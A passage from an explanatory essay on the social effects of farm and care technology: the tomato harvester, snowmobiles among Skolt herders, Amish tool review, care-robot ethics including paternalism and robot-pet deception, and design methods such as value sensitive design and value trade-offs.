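Many economists count a change as a potential improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually compensate them. The harvester passes that test easily, but a picker who lost her job and received no compensation is still worse off. The test also treats a dollar saved by a canning company as equal to a dollar lost by a farm labourer, who probably needed it more.

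Small growers lost out as well. The political theorist Langdon Winner reported in 1980 that the number of California tomato growers had fallen from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. The machines cost more than $50,000 each, so they suited large farms best. Winner also cited an estimate that 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the late 1970s. He thought the university's research had consistently favoured large growers, though he didn't think anyone had plotted against the labourers.

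Defenders of the harvester can reply that many of the jobs might have disappeared anyway. The Bracero programme brought Mexican labourers to American farms on temporary contracts until 1964, and *Decades of development lead to mechanization of agriculture* (Vegetable Growers News, 2016) notes that its end made harvest workers harder to find. Without a machine, some growers might have stopped planting tomatoes, and the canneries might have moved to Mexico. If so, comparing employment before and after the harvester exaggerates the harm it caused. The larger crop also created some work in transport and canning.

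It is harder to say who gained. Shoppers benefited if canned tomatoes became cheaper, but the few companies that bought most of the crop may have kept part of the saving.

The United Farm Workers, a labour union, later asked the state to stop funding research that would put people out of work until someone had studied its social effects and the state had arranged compensation. *No Hands Touch the Land*, an article in the campaigning magazine *Science for the People*, reports that a vice-president of the University of California admitted that none of the university's 1,500 agricultural scientists was analysing the effects of its research. He said they were mainly concerned with producing food and fibre.

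### Three ways the harm arose

The most obvious remedy would have been different in each case. In Bali, the old practice controlled pests by leaving a whole valley fallow at once, but nobody had measured this effect. Officials could count how many crops a farmer planted in a year, but not the pests that never hatched. To repair this sort of harm, someone has to find out what the old practice did and make sure it still gets done. An irrigation office could have kept the rice growing by issuing the same schedule as the temples.

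The Kaldoaivi herders made a similar mistake on a smaller scale and soon corrected it. When they got snowmobiles, they stopped using dogs to move the reindeer into the corral. They later brought the dogs back, and they still relied on people on foot or on skis for the last stage, since snowmobiles frightened the herd. The herders could see the problem at the next roundup, whereas a Balinese farmer could not easily tell from his own field that his neighbours had caused his pest problem by planting at the wrong time.

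The tomato harvester did what its designers intended and saved growers money, but pickers lost work. Compensation could have repaired much of this harm. Similarly, poorer Skolt herders might have stayed in business if they had shared snowmobiles or had cheap loans. Sharing was possible in principle, since in 1962 the Kaldoaivi district bought two snowmobiles for its members to try. But a tool can also shift power, which is harder to compensate for. Helander-Renvall says that herders with modern equipment tended to control herding in Kaldoaivi, so others had less influence over how everyone worked.

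Snowmobiles also damaged relationships that some people valued. If the Finnish government had given every Skolt family a free snowmobile and petrol for life, the poorer families could have kept up, but the reindeer would still have become wilder. A herder who enjoyed living among tame animals would have lost that, and money might have consoled him without bringing the tame herd back.

Relationships between herders changed as well. Itkonen describes a tradition of "free help", in which a herder helps a neighbour without payment and expects help from somebody when he needs it. Herders also looked after the reindeer of owners who couldn't come to a roundup. As herds grew larger and fewer people owned them, households relied more on their own workers. Itkonen attributes this change to both machines and state policy. He also thinks the change was a practical loss, because the same kind of cooperation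 had helped three herders start a meat-processing firm.

In Bali, an irrigation office with a perfect schedule would have saved the harvest but given farmers no reason to meet at the temple. Whether that left a farmer worse off would depend on what the ceremonies meant to him. Some young Skolt herders may likewise have preferred driving a snowmobile to weeks in the cold with a tame herd.

### How the Amish review new tools

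The Amish are a Christian group, mostly in the United States, who travel by horse and buggy and avoid many modern machines. Donald Kraybill, a sociologist who has studied them for decades, told the American broadcaster NPR that they don't assume newer technology is better (Brady, 2013). They do use some modern equipment. Brady describes an Amish workshop in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, with a propane-powered forklift, cordless drills and a refrigerated milk tank.

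Each Amish church has a set of rules, the *Ordnung*, and its leaders and members discuss whether to change them. An Amish speaker in Amish America's *2013 Amish Conference* says the difficulty is deciding which innovations would strengthen the community and which would weaken it. A church can therefore reject a tool because it works too well, for instance if it saves so much labour that a family no longer needs to work together.

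The Lancaster churches had to make such a decision in the late 1960s, when dairies wanted farmers to cool their milk in large refrigerated tanks instead of cans. The tanks normally ran on electricity from the public grid, which the churches forbade, and the dairies also wanted to collect milk on Sundays. According to Kraybill's *The Riddle of Amish Culture*, the bishops accepted the tanks provided that diesel engines powered the cooling and batteries powered the stirring, and the dairies agreed not to collect on Sundays.

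The churches also allowed milking machines, but not pipelines that carry the milk from the cow to the tank. Lancaster Barns, a barn seller, still lists pipelines among the things the Ordnung prohibits. A pipeline makes it easier to milk a large herd with few people, much as a milking robot does. Without one, farms tend to stay small and the children have work. The tank was different because a family that refused it might have had no buyer for its milk and might have had to leave farming.

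This review takes account of effects that the university's engineers in California had no duty to consider. But it depends on predictions, which can be wrong, and a ban makes them hard to check because nobody sees what the tool would have done. The ban on pipelines also has a drawback that people see every day, since somebody has to carry the milk, and a farmer with a bad back might reasonably think his church has put small herds too far ahead of his health.

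He can try to persuade the others, but if he openly disobeys, he risks excommunication. In 1964 the Lancaster bishops barred four church districts from communion for not enforcing the rules on modern machinery, according to the Wikipedia article *New Order Amish*. In February 1966, thirty families under threat of excommunication held a separate service, and by April the new group had grown to 65 families. Accepting a machine can also split a church. In 1927, half of an Old Order Mennonite congregation, from a related tradition, refused communion after their bishop approved of cars, according to the Penn State University Press.

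The Lancaster Amish allow more technology than many other Amish groups, but another Wikipedia article, *Lancaster Amish affiliation*, notes that they practise strict shunning. Members limit contact with people who were baptised and then left or were expelled, and may refuse to eat at the same table as them. A farmer who wants a milk pipeline may therefore have to choose between protecting his back and eating with his parents. If he stays and carries the milk, he will appear to support the rule against pipelines, so an outsider who defers to the church's decision can't assume that the farmer agrees with it.

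## When should designers set aside the user's own values?

Most robots affect several people who want different things, so a designer who defers to one of them may have to overrule another. A robot that lifts an older woman also affects the daughter who pays for it and the carer who works the controls. On a farm, the farmer usually buys the robot, but it also affects hired workers and animals.

### Whose values are at stake

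In South Korea, older people and care workers seem to want different things from robots. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports surveys by a Kyung Hee University research institute of 104 people aged 65 and over living in the community and 115 nursing home workers. The older people mainly wanted help with safety. Among them, 32.7% wanted a robot to check on them while they used the bathroom or bathed, and 30.8% wanted help getting to the bathroom at night. The workers most wanted help moving people, for instance from a bed to a wheelchair, and rated this the heaviest part of their work.

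These wishes could conflict. Of the older people surveyed, 31.7% worried about a robot touching them and 29.8% worried that fewer people would visit them, and a lifting robot might lead to both. The surveys don't show that this happens in nursing homes, because the older people surveyed didn't live in one. Some of the wishes are compatible. Workers most often asked for a robot that supports people while they walk (39.1%), which would suit a resident who wants to walk to lunch.

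Li (2022) points out in *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era* that discussions of autonomy in care tend to focus on older people and overlook the staff. A carer in Suzhou, China, told Li about a robot that handled residents' urine and faeces. Residents had to stay in one position and the machine rubbed their skin, so the carers ended up doing the job themselves. In that home, deferring to the carers would have helped the residents as well.

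The European research project ACCOMPANY looked at what people think should happen when the parties disagree. It held 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and Britain with 123 older people, relatives and paid carers, who discussed four invented cases:

- Marie has leg ulcers and ignores her robot's suggestions that she get up and walk.
- Frank is happy to talk about fishing with one old friend, but his daughter wants the robot to get him to join an online forum.
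- Nina's robot won't help her until she asks politely.
- Louis falls about once a week. He uses his robot to play poker online, and he doesn't want it to tell his daughters-in-law when he falls.

Most participants looked for a compromise. One suggested that Frank try the forum and drop it if he didn't like it. A paid carer wanted Marie to choose the times of her walks so they wouldn't clash with her favourite television programme. If no compromise worked, the older participants tended to think the older person's wishes should prevail. Relatives relied more on persuasion but accepted that they might have to give in. Paid carers were less willing to concede.

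Safety was the main exception. In all the groups, the prevailing view was that Louis's robot should call for help if he couldn't get up, even if he didn't want it to. Participants would let him decide, within limits, how long it waited and perhaps whom it called, but not let him switch the alarm off.

The researchers had written the cases to bring out conflicts between values they had already chosen, and argued beforehand that autonomy should usually come first. Participants might have raised other values if they had discussed different cases. The participants were also talking about imaginary people, and someone who would let Louis's robot call for help might feel differently about her own robot doing so.

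### Three reasons to defer

People usually know their own lives better than a designer does. Marie sometimes puts her bad leg down so that her cat can sit more comfortably on her lap, and no engineer would guess that reason from a record of her movements. But she may know less about how ulcers heal, so her knowledge gives designers more reason to defer to her about how she likes to spend the day than about medicine.

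People also have a right to run their own lives, even badly, because a right to decide would be worth little if it covered only good decisions. Louis often loses money at poker. His daughters-in-law may be right that he would be better off if he stopped, but it is his money, and a man of 45 wouldn't need their permission to play.

A person's values also partly determine what benefits her. A designer could know everything about Joan's health and still choose badly if he ignored how much she hates being handled. This reason to respect her values is strongest on a desire theory of well-being. A hedonist would count Joan's values only to the extent that they affect how she feels. An objective list theorist could think that company is good for her even if she doesn't value it, though most such lists also include freedom.

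These reasons don't always apply together. A man who refuses a bed alarm because he thinks it reads his thoughts has no special knowledge of alarms, and refusing may do him no good. He may still have a right to refuse, depending on whether he can understand the decision.

### When a preference rests on a mistake

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for their own good. John Stuart Mill gave the example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge without knowing the danger. Mill thought that if there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back without infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Philosophers call this soft paternalism, which applies when people don't understand what they are choosing or aren't choosing freely. Hard paternalism would stop him even if he knew the risk and accepted it.

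Designers usually have months to warn people, so they rarely have the passer-by's excuse. Suppose a woman refuses a bed sensor because she thinks it is a camera. Someone can show her that it isn't. If she still refuses, she has another reason, and the designer can ask what it is. In the Korean survey, the older people's most common worry, at 41.3%, was that a robot would be hard to use. They may well be right, and if so, the designer should make the robot easier to use.

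It is also easy to mistake a difference in values for a false belief. When Louis falls, he usually gets up again with the robot's help. He knows what can happen when he doesn't, because he once lay on the floor for several hours and got a bladder infection. His family might say that he underestimates the danger, but he may just mind the fuss more than the risk. A Dutch carer suggested an alarm that would go off only if he stayed in the same spot for ten minutes. That would catch many of the dangerous falls and spare him the fuss about the others.

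### When people have learned to want less

Someone who is used to having little may ask for too little, even when she knows all the facts. Amartya Sen discussed a health survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Among widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. Sen concluded that people who have long gone without may adjust their desires, and even their complaints, to what seems possible. Martha Nussbaum used similar cases from India to argue that governments should judge how people live by what they are able to do and be, not only by whether they are satisfied.

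Such adaptive preferences are likely in care homes. A resident who has learned that the staff are always busy may say that a robot is enough company. In the Orix Living survey in Japan, over a quarter of those in favour of physical care from a robot would have preferred a human carer but felt they would be imposing. Farm workers may adjust too. A fruit picker may say she doesn't mind a robot timing her because she needs the job.

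The philosopher Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), accepts that some preferences are adaptive but objects to treating people who have them as unable to decide for themselves. She is concerned with preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, were formed in bad conditions and would probably change in better ones. Even someone with such preferences may be making the best bargain she can. A resident who settles for the robot may be saving her requests for what matters most, such as prompt help getting to the toilet. Khader recommends improving people's options and talking with them about what they want, which also lets outsiders discover when they have misjudged someone.

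The philosopher Robert Sparrow and the aged-care consultant Linda Sparrow argue in *In the hands of machines* (2006) that researchers should ask older people to compare a robot with realistic alternatives, such as more expensive human care or shorter visits from a person, rather than with no carer at all. If the resident would rather have ten minutes with a carer than all day with the robot, her contentment with the robot is mostly evidence of how few carers there are.

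Adjusting to circumstances isn't always a loss, however. A man who gives up mountain walking at 85 and takes up birdwatching has adapted, and his new preferences don't need correcting. Disabled people often rate their own lives much higher than outsiders expect, and the outsiders may be wrong.

### When other people bear the cost

After Louis's long wait on the floor, his daughters-in-law took turns staying with him until he recovered. One British carer would have told him that he wasn't the only person involved, and that they couldn't go on supporting him at home unless he accepted the alarm. This seems fair, since they would have to nurse him. But almost anything an old man does may worry his relatives, and if worry were enough to overrule him, he could decide very little. The participants generally accepted relatives' claims about the care they provided, but didn't think relatives could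 stop Louis playing poker to protect their inheritance.

A resident's preference can also harm a carer's health. If the resident insists on being lifted by hand, a carer can reasonably refuse to risk injuring her back. The manager should then explain that the hoist is there to protect the carer. The resident may have been comfortable being lifted by hand, so he should not claim that the hoist is for her own good.

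Designers have a reason to set aside a farmer's wishes when following them would harm his cows, because he can't consent on their behalf. *Re-capturing bovine life* contrasts the claim that milking robots give cows freedom with the ways the machines also control them. Suppose a farmer wants eighty cows to share a milking stall that serves about sixty. Timid cows might have to wait until the middle of the night to be milked, and their udders might get sore. Even if the farmer is willing to get less milk, the manufacturer has a reason to refuse his request because of the harm to the cows, although he is the customer.

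Cows can't tell us what they prefer, but the milking records would show which ones came only at night. This behaviour needs interpreting, because a cow may walk into the stall for the feed rather than because she likes it there. Some animal welfare scientists also think that animals benefit from making choices and coping with moderate challenges, so the system that requires the least of a cow may not be the best for her.

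### When a culture's official values aren't everyone's

A designer who wants to respect a culture may end up deferring to its most powerful members. Filial piety, for example, is officially a duty of all children, but women often provide most of the care. In Japan, the eldest son's wife traditionally looked after his parents. During the 1990s, women's groups led by the writer Keiko Higuchi campaigned for public care insurance, partly to relieve women of this work. Shortly before the insurance began in 2000, some conservative politicians objected that it would undermine the fine custom of children caring for their parents. Both sides were Japanese, so a designer couldn't have settled the dispute by following Japanese values.

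Women also do most of this work in countries where people rarely speak of filial piety. Sparrow and Sparrow note that most people who care for older relatives in Australia are women, mainly wives and daughters. In the European case, two of Louis's sons live in his town, but their wives bring his food, clean and do his laundry, and want the robot to alert them when he falls. If a manufacturer made the nearest female relative the default contact, that setting would match what many families do and help to keep the work with women.

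A designer would be careless to assume that a daughter who nurses her mother secretly resents it, since she may think it is the most worthwhile thing she does. It would be just as careless to make the opposite error, which the philosopher Uma Narayan has criticised, of dismissing women who object to their own culture's traditions as westernised, as though the culture belonged only to those who approve of it. Without judging filial piety, the designer can ask the daughter what she wants while her father and brothers are out of the room, and leave the robot's contact field blank until somebody volunteers.

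### A robot cat that someone takes to be alive

Imagine that Rose, who has dementia, has a robot cat that she believes is alive. She strokes it for hours and saves it bits of ham from her lunch. Her carers could correct her, but she would soon forget, and her mistake seems to be part of what she enjoys.

Sparrow and Sparrow think it is wrong to give people companions that work this way. They agree that, other things being equal, it is better for people to be happy. But they argue that most people want friends who really care about them, not just the belief that they have some, so an illusion leaves the desire unfulfilled, as in Nozick's experience machine. They add that people have a minor duty to see the world as it is, and that someone who deceives a person to make her happy treats her as an object to manage. In an earlier article, *The march of the robot dogs*, Sparrow wrote that the affection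 robot pets require is sentimentality of "a morally deplorable sort".

The duty to see the world accurately can hardly apply to Rose if dementia prevents her from doing so. The argument about desires is stronger, but it depends on what she wants. The robot cat satisfies a desire for something soft to stroke, but not a desire for a cat that is fond of her. In *Robots in aged care*, Sparrow (2015) relies less on desires than on objective elements of welfare. On that view, a life spent entirely in the care of robots would be bad even for people who were happy with it. This is a good reason not to let the cat replace Rose's visitors, but a weaker reason to take it away while they still come.

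Others argue that a robot pet need not deceive anyone. Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, discuss Tom Sorell and Heather Draper's view that deception requires an intention to create a false belief. Paro can comfort people without anyone intending them to think it is a real seal. Sorell and Draper also hold that deception in robotics is wrong only when the deceiver manipulates people for personal benefit. Mark Coeckelbergh compares social robots to a magic show, where the audience helps create the illusion and can enjoy it without being fooled.

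Amanda and Noel Sharkey, who study robots at the University of Sheffield, reply that people can be victims of a deception that nobody intended. Toy makers didn't design baby dolls to fool people with dementia, yet some people with dementia have given up their beds so that the doll could sleep well. A person with dementia is also less likely than a theatre audience to know that she is watching a trick. But the Sharkeys judge a deception by the harm it does, so they don't think every deception is wrong. Someone might neglect other people for the sake of her robot or become anxious about it, and her family might visit less because she seemed to have company. At Sakura, Ito spoke to other people less once she had Paro, which is the kind of effect that worries the Sharkeys.

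This is the most useful approach to Rose's case, because her carers can look for these harms. They can see whether she panics while the cat is charging, refuses to go to meals without it, or gets fewer visits from her son. If none of this happens, the cat probably does her more good than harm, given the evidence that Paro calms some people.

The carers still have to decide what to say when Rose asks whether the cat has had its supper. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (2023) notes that human carers may already deceive people with dementia to spare them distress or ensure they get the care they need, so a robot that fully imitated a carer would sometimes deceive too. The Ethics Centre's *Can robots solve our aged care crisis* mentions the view that Rose's belief shouldn't matter if it comforts her. But leaving her with the belief is different from adding to it. A carer can truthfully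 tell Rose that she looks after the cat very well. A manufacturer that made the cat cry whenever she put it down would be exploiting her mistake.

Designers may not need much pretence for people without dementia. Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don’t Pretend To Be Human* (2026) describes a study in Singapore in which 140 people aged 60 to 89 tried a talking chatbot. Participants were more inclined to use it if they found its responses genuine, and less inclined if they found it more human-like. These are only correlations, and the study tested a chatbot rather than a robot cat, so it can't show whether Rose would enjoy hers as much if she knew what it was.

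It is also unclear who should be responsible for the effects of such an attachment. In *Heartstrings and Hardware*, Abbasian and Ashar raise this question about LOVOT, a soft robot with large eyes that some people with dementia have enjoyed holding. They suggest that the developer, the care home or the staff might be responsible. It would be sensible to hold each responsible for what it controls. The developer decides how the robot behaves when its owner puts it down, and the home decides whether the robot replaces an afternoon visit.

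### Earlier wishes or present enjoyment

Suppose Rose taught biology for forty years. Before she fell ill, she told her daughter that she never wanted to end up cuddling a toy, but now she won't let go of one.

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986) pointed out that the interests of a person with dementia can differ depending on whether we consider her as she is now or her life as a whole. He gave priority to the whole life. His later work distinguishes experiential interests, which are in enjoying things, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good. Bae, in *Interpreting and improving advance directives*, illustrates experiential interests with golf. A casual golfer's life is better for the pleasure of playing, but people who don't enjoy golf aren't making a mistake. If someone's critical interests go unmet, however, her life is worse even if she doesn't notice.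 On this view, Rose's afternoons with the cat serve an experiential interest but may damage her critical interest in not living like that.

Dworkin's best-known example was Margo, a cheerful woman with dementia. He asked what doctors should do if she had earlier signed a document refusing life-saving treatment once she had dementia. He thought respect for her required them to follow it. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* explains that he considered ignoring her instructions the greater cruelty, because it would compromise her autonomy and dignity.

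The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, replied that doctors should sometimes disregard such instructions when the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life. According to Menzel (2015), Dresser and John Robertson both hold that the patient's interests have changed and that she no longer has the autonomy with which she made her earlier choice, so good care means serving her current interests.

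One could support Dresser's conclusion by arguing that Rose is no longer the person who taught biology, so the teacher's wishes would be one woman's wishes about another woman's cat. Dworkin rejects this argument in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* because he thinks a person survives serious dementia. But the case for present enjoyment doesn't require Rose to be a different person, since people's interests can change while they remain the same person. In *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, Hawkins also opposes Dworkin's view that it would be best for some contented patients to die.

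In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska disputes Dworkin's assumption that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests. Many can still think something is worth caring about, even if they can't plan how to pursue it. One of her examples is a man with Alzheimer's disease who was proud to help with a psychologist's research and dismissed the games at his day centre as filler. Someone like him might find a robot cat insulting now, whatever he had said ten years earlier.

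Jaworska's view also complicates Rose's case. If Rose thinks she is looking after an animal that needs her, the cat may matter to her as her pupils once did. But that makes her false belief more serious, because the cat doesn't need her.

Dworkin and Dresser were arguing about life-saving treatment, where refusal is final, whereas Rose's daughter can take the robot cat away and bring it back the next day. Because so little is at stake, Rose's obvious pleasure should usually outweigh a remark she made before she knew what dementia would be like. The remark is still a reason for her daughter to find out whether Rose would be as happy with visits from a real cat, and to keep photographs of her with the toy off the home's website.

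### Refusing, persuading and imposing

Each view suggests a different approach to designing robot cats. Dworkin, Dresser and Jaworska weren't writing about robots, so their rows apply their arguments to a new case.

| View | What it implies for the designer |
|---|---|
| Sparrow and Sparrow | Don't make companions that benefit people only by misleading them |
| Sorell and Draper | Make the cat, provided nobody uses it to manipulate its owner for gain |
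| Sharkey and Sharkey | Judge it by its likely effects on people, whatever the maker intended |
| Dworkin | Find out whether the person would once have thought it degrading |
| Dresser | Go by how she responds to it now |
| Jaworska | Find out what she still cares about, as well as what she enjoys |

A designer who disagrees with a user's values can refuse to build what she wants, try to persuade her, or impose something on her. Refusing usually needs the least justification. Rose's right to make decisions about her own life doesn't entitle her to a particular firm's robot cat. An engineer who finds robot companions degrading can decline to make them, but that opinion wouldn't give him the right to take hers away. Refusing still deprives some people of a robot they would have enjoyed, and if only one firm could make it, that firm would in effect be deciding for everyone.

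Persuasion respects a person's right to decide as long as the reasons are true and she can say no. One participant in the European focus groups suggested that Frank's daughter open the fishing forum and pretend she had pressed the wrong button. That trick is fairly harmless, but it isn't persuasion. A nurse who asks Marie to go for a walk will eventually give up, but a robot never gets tired and could keep asking until she obeyed just to make it stop.

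Good persuasion also has to address the person's own reasons. Marie is afraid of falling, so offering her something to hold on to might help. If she instead disliked walking in the rain, a robot's cheerful offer to come along would not address her reason. Many participants doubted that a robot could tell such reasons apart, and wanted a person to do the persuading.

Imposing means doing something the person has refused, or withholding something she needs until she complies. Nina's robot imposes good manners by refusing to help her, which participants generally disliked. Some feared that Marie would go thirsty if her robot tried to make her fetch her own water by refusing to bring it. Imposing is easiest to justify when the harm is serious and likely, nothing milder would prevent it, and either the person can't understand the decision or others would suffer much of the harm. Sharkey and Sharkey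 (2012) similarly weigh society's duty of care against people's rights, and think the balance depends partly on a person's mental faculties. A diagnosis of dementia does not by itself justify imposing, since Rose may be unable to manage her savings but able to decide that she doesn't want a bath.

In 2008 Roger Orpwood and colleagues described a smart home for a man with dementia that restricted him very little. It turned off the cooker if he left it on for some time, but he could override this. If he went near the front door at night, it played a recording of his daughter encouraging him to go back to bed. If he went out anyway, it alerted the staff. He slept better, and the system did not stop him from leaving. But the recording may have worked partly because he thought his daughter was there.

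## How can designers resolve conflicts between performance and values?

Orpwood and colleagues' smart home protected a man with dementia without locking him in, although his safety and freedom could easily have conflicted. Researchers have developed several methods for finding designs that avoid such conflicts, and for deciding what to do when no such design exists.

### Value sensitive design

In value sensitive design, designers identify the values of everyone a technology affects and turn them into requirements. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn of the University of Washington developed it for technology in general. It consists of three linked investigations:

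- In the conceptual investigation, designers work out whom the robot will affect, which values are at stake and what those values mean.
- In the empirical investigation, they interview and observe those people to learn what they care about and how they live or work now.
- In the technical investigation, they study how particular features help or hinder those values, and design the robot accordingly.

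Some of the people affected never use the robot. A lifting robot, for example, might affect the resident's daughter and the cleaner who has to push it out of the way. IoF2020's *From use case to show case*, a guideline for small firms that make digital farm technology, adapts the method to farming. IoF2020 suggests finding out what people value through a workshop in which they list the pros and cons of a planned technology and then choose their top three values. A firm planning a milking robot might learn this way that its customers care about grazing.

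Designers are supposed to repeat the investigations, but they often don't. Schmiedel, Zhong and Eyssel (2023), in *Towards a Wave Approach for Value Sensitive Design in Social Robotics*, therefore propose that a team first identify values, then build them into the robot, and then test it with the people affected. If the test goes badly, the team has to find out which of three things went wrong.

Hug, the lifting robot, illustrates all three. If its engineers thought only about carers' backs and overlooked the talk and touch that went with lifting, they had the wrong values and needed to consult the carers again. If they had known that touch mattered but had asked only for padded arms, they would have had the right value but the wrong requirement. If they had asked for a robot that fitted the corridors but built one too wide, they would only have needed to fix the machine.

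### Checking a robot against good care

A general list of values can leave out things that matter in nursing. In *Designing Robots for Care*, van Wynsberghe (2012) adapted value sensitive design to robots that become part of the relationship between nurse and patient. She drew on the political theorist Joan Tronto, who divides care into four phases, each calling for a different quality: noticing a need (attentiveness), taking responsibility for meeting it (responsibility), doing the work (competence) and seeing how the other person responds (responsiveness). Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Ethical Design of Social Robots in Aged Care* that van Wynsberghe replaces responsiveness with reciprocity to emphasise what passes in both directions between carer and patient.

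To use her method, a designer first describes how people now do a care task in a particular place, and how these four qualities appear in it. The designer then describes the robot, and finally the same task with the robot included. In a bed bath, for instance, the nurse's chat prepares the patient for being touched, and the temperature of the water shows whether the nurse is competent. The bath also builds trust, and a patient who trusts her nurse is more likely to be honest about her symptoms later.

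Van Wynsberghe's *Understanding the complexity of care in context* compares two Japanese machines for lifting patients in a nursing home. RI-MAN is a robot that lifts people by itself, and HAL is a powered suit that takes some of the weight for the carer wearing it. She starts with the mechanical lift many homes already use. The nurse is in the room but has to watch the remote control, and the patient hangs too high for the two to make eye contact.

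RI-MAN would do all of the lifting, so the patient would have no human touch or eye contact and learn to trust the machine instead of the carer. With HAL, the carer still holds the patient and each can respond to the other, while the suit supplies part of the strength. Van Wynsberghe concludes that HAL is the ethically sound choice in hospitals and nursing homes, where patients need to trust their carers. She adds that using RI-MAN in someone's own home is a different case.

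The result also depends on what the robot replaces. HAL would bring back some touch in a home that uses mechanical lifts, but at Sakura, where carers lifted by hand, it would only have preserved the touch that was already there. Van Wynsberghe's claim about trust is plausible for Mavis, who values the carer's touch. Joan, who hates being handled, might get on better with her carers if they never had to hold her. Van Wynsberghe's comparison is an argument, not an experiment, so we can't tell from it which reaction is more common.

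Some carers who wear such suits find them helpful. *Identification of care tasks for the use of wearable transfer support robots* describes facilities that had used suits every day for more than two years. All 18 carers who used one model agreed at least somewhat that it reduced the physical burden, and about two thirds of those who used HAL gave a positive answer. But the study included only facilities that had kept using the suits, so it can't show how many others tried them and stopped.

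Kurata, Jiang and colleagues (2025) also tried to preserve touch. *Experimental investigation of a powered lifting assistance device* describes their two-cable lift, which leaves the carer in direct contact with the patient. The machine detects from cable tension how the carer wants to move the patient. Twelve people, four of them physiotherapists, tried the prototype on a dummy, so nobody yet knows how it feels to a patient.

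Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015), in *When Should We Use Care Robots*, offer a way to decide which part of a task to give to a machine. They distinguish goal-directed activities, such as driving to work, from practice-oriented ones, such as an evening with friends, which people value largely for their own sake. Lifting a patient can be both, since it gets her into a wheelchair and also gives her and the carer a chance to build a relationship. They argue that a robot may take over the goal-directed part if it leaves the practice-oriented part to people.

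This advice is useful when the parts can be separated, as they seem to be with HAL. At Sakura, however, people joked and gossiped because lifting brought them together. If a machine had done all the lifting, the home would have had to find another occasion for the jokes and gossip.

The checks may also need to cover the carer's side of the relationship. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* proposes that they include emotional labour, the work of managing feelings as part of a job, and the risk of exploitation. For example, a carer in a powered suit might keep all her warm contact with residents but still be worse off if her manager used the suit to justify giving her twice as many lifts.

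### From a value to a requirement

A team that knows it should protect privacy still has to decide what to build. Ibo van de Poel notes in *Design for values* that all design rests on value judgements, at least implicitly. He makes them explicit with a value hierarchy, which has values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. A norm is what respecting the value would involve in a given case, and a requirement is what the machine must do to meet the norm.

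In an invented example, Peggy is 84 and lives alone. About twice a year she falls and can't get up, and the last time she lay on the kitchen floor for five hours. Her son, who lives far away, wants to install a fall-detection camera, but Peggy refuses to be filmed. The neighbour who has her spare key is willing to come when an alarm goes off, but not if it goes off every other night.

The designer talks to all three and draws up this hierarchy:

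| Value | Norm | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Peggy should not lie on the floor for long | Detect at least 90% of the falls after which she can't get up, and call for help within five minutes |
| Privacy | Nothing should film Peggy at home | No camera |
| Independence | Her son should not be able to follow her daily routine | Send nothing out of the flat except alarms |
| Fairness | The neighbour should not keep coming round for nothing | No more than two false alarms a month |

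The designer can read the table from left to right to work out what to build, or from right to left to find out why a requirement is there. Neither direction follows from logic alone. For example, someone else could accept the value of safety and conclude that Peggy should fall less often, which would lead to handrails instead of a detector. Knowing the norms also helps the designer assess new devices. An engineer who knew only that Peggy wanted no camera might accept a hidden microphone that followed her around the flat.

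### Trade-offs and the trouble with adding up

At first the designer has three devices to choose from. The first is an ordinary camera connected to a call centre. The second is a camera that shows Peggy as a stick figure and deletes the pictures at once. The third is a pendant with an alarm button, which she sometimes forgets to wear and couldn't press if she were unconscious. The detection rates are invented, and the designer assigned the privacy scores, which are out of ten.

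| Device | Falls detected | False alarms a month | Films her? | Privacy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera | 97% | 1 | Yes | 2 |
| Stick-figure camera | 95% | 1 | Yes, but keeps no pictures | 5 |
| Pendant | 60% | 1 | No | 10 |

One of van de Poel's options is a trade-off, in which more of one value makes up for less of another. The designer might turn the detection rates into scores out of ten and give detection 70% of the weight and privacy 30%. The stick-figure camera would then score highest, at about 8.2, compared with 7.4 for the ordinary camera and 7.2 for the pendant. This method assumes that good enough detection can make up for filming Peggy, but she says it can't. Cost–benefit analysis, which converts both values into money, relies on the same assumption. As with the Hoist and the Frame, the result of the trade-off also depends on the weights and scales.

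Designers can also use a calculation called maximin, which means choosing the device whose worst score is highest. The worst scores are 2 for the ordinary camera, 5 for the stick-figure camera and 6 for the pendant, so they would choose the pendant. They don't need weights for this, but they still have to assume that a 5 for privacy is worse than a 6 for detection.

If the designer tries to avoid such assumptions by only ranking the devices on each value, there may be no clear winner. For example, three other sensors, A, B and C, could rank in that order for detection, B, C, A for privacy, and C, A, B for price. A then beats B on detection and price, B beats C on detection and privacy, and C beats A on privacy and price. Whichever one the designer picks, another beats it on two of the three values.

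The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any procedure that combines only rankings runs into this kind of trouble, because it must break at least one of a few conditions that seem reasonable. One condition is that no single criterion always decides the result, and another is that the ranking of two options doesn't depend on a third. Arrow wrote about voters, but van de Poel points out that the theorem applies equally to values in design. Trade-offs and maximin avoid this result only by assuming that the designer can compare amounts of different values.

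### Minimum thresholds

Designers can instead set a minimum for each value and reject any device that misses one, however well it does on the others. They don't need a common scale for privacy and safety, but they do have to decide how much of each is enough.

None of the three devices meets Peggy's thresholds, because both cameras film her and the pendant detects too few falls. Installing the ordinary camera only in the living room and hall would not help, because it would still film her there and would miss falls in the bathroom.

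Thresholds can hide a trade-off. If the designer lowered the detection threshold to 55%, the pendant would pass, and if he raised it to 96%, only the ordinary camera would. He should therefore explain what the thresholds mean to Peggy and the others and agree them before he sees the test results, or he may choose thresholds that suit the device he prefers. With two serious falls a year, for example, a device that detects 90% of them would miss about one every five years, while the pendant would miss almost one a year.

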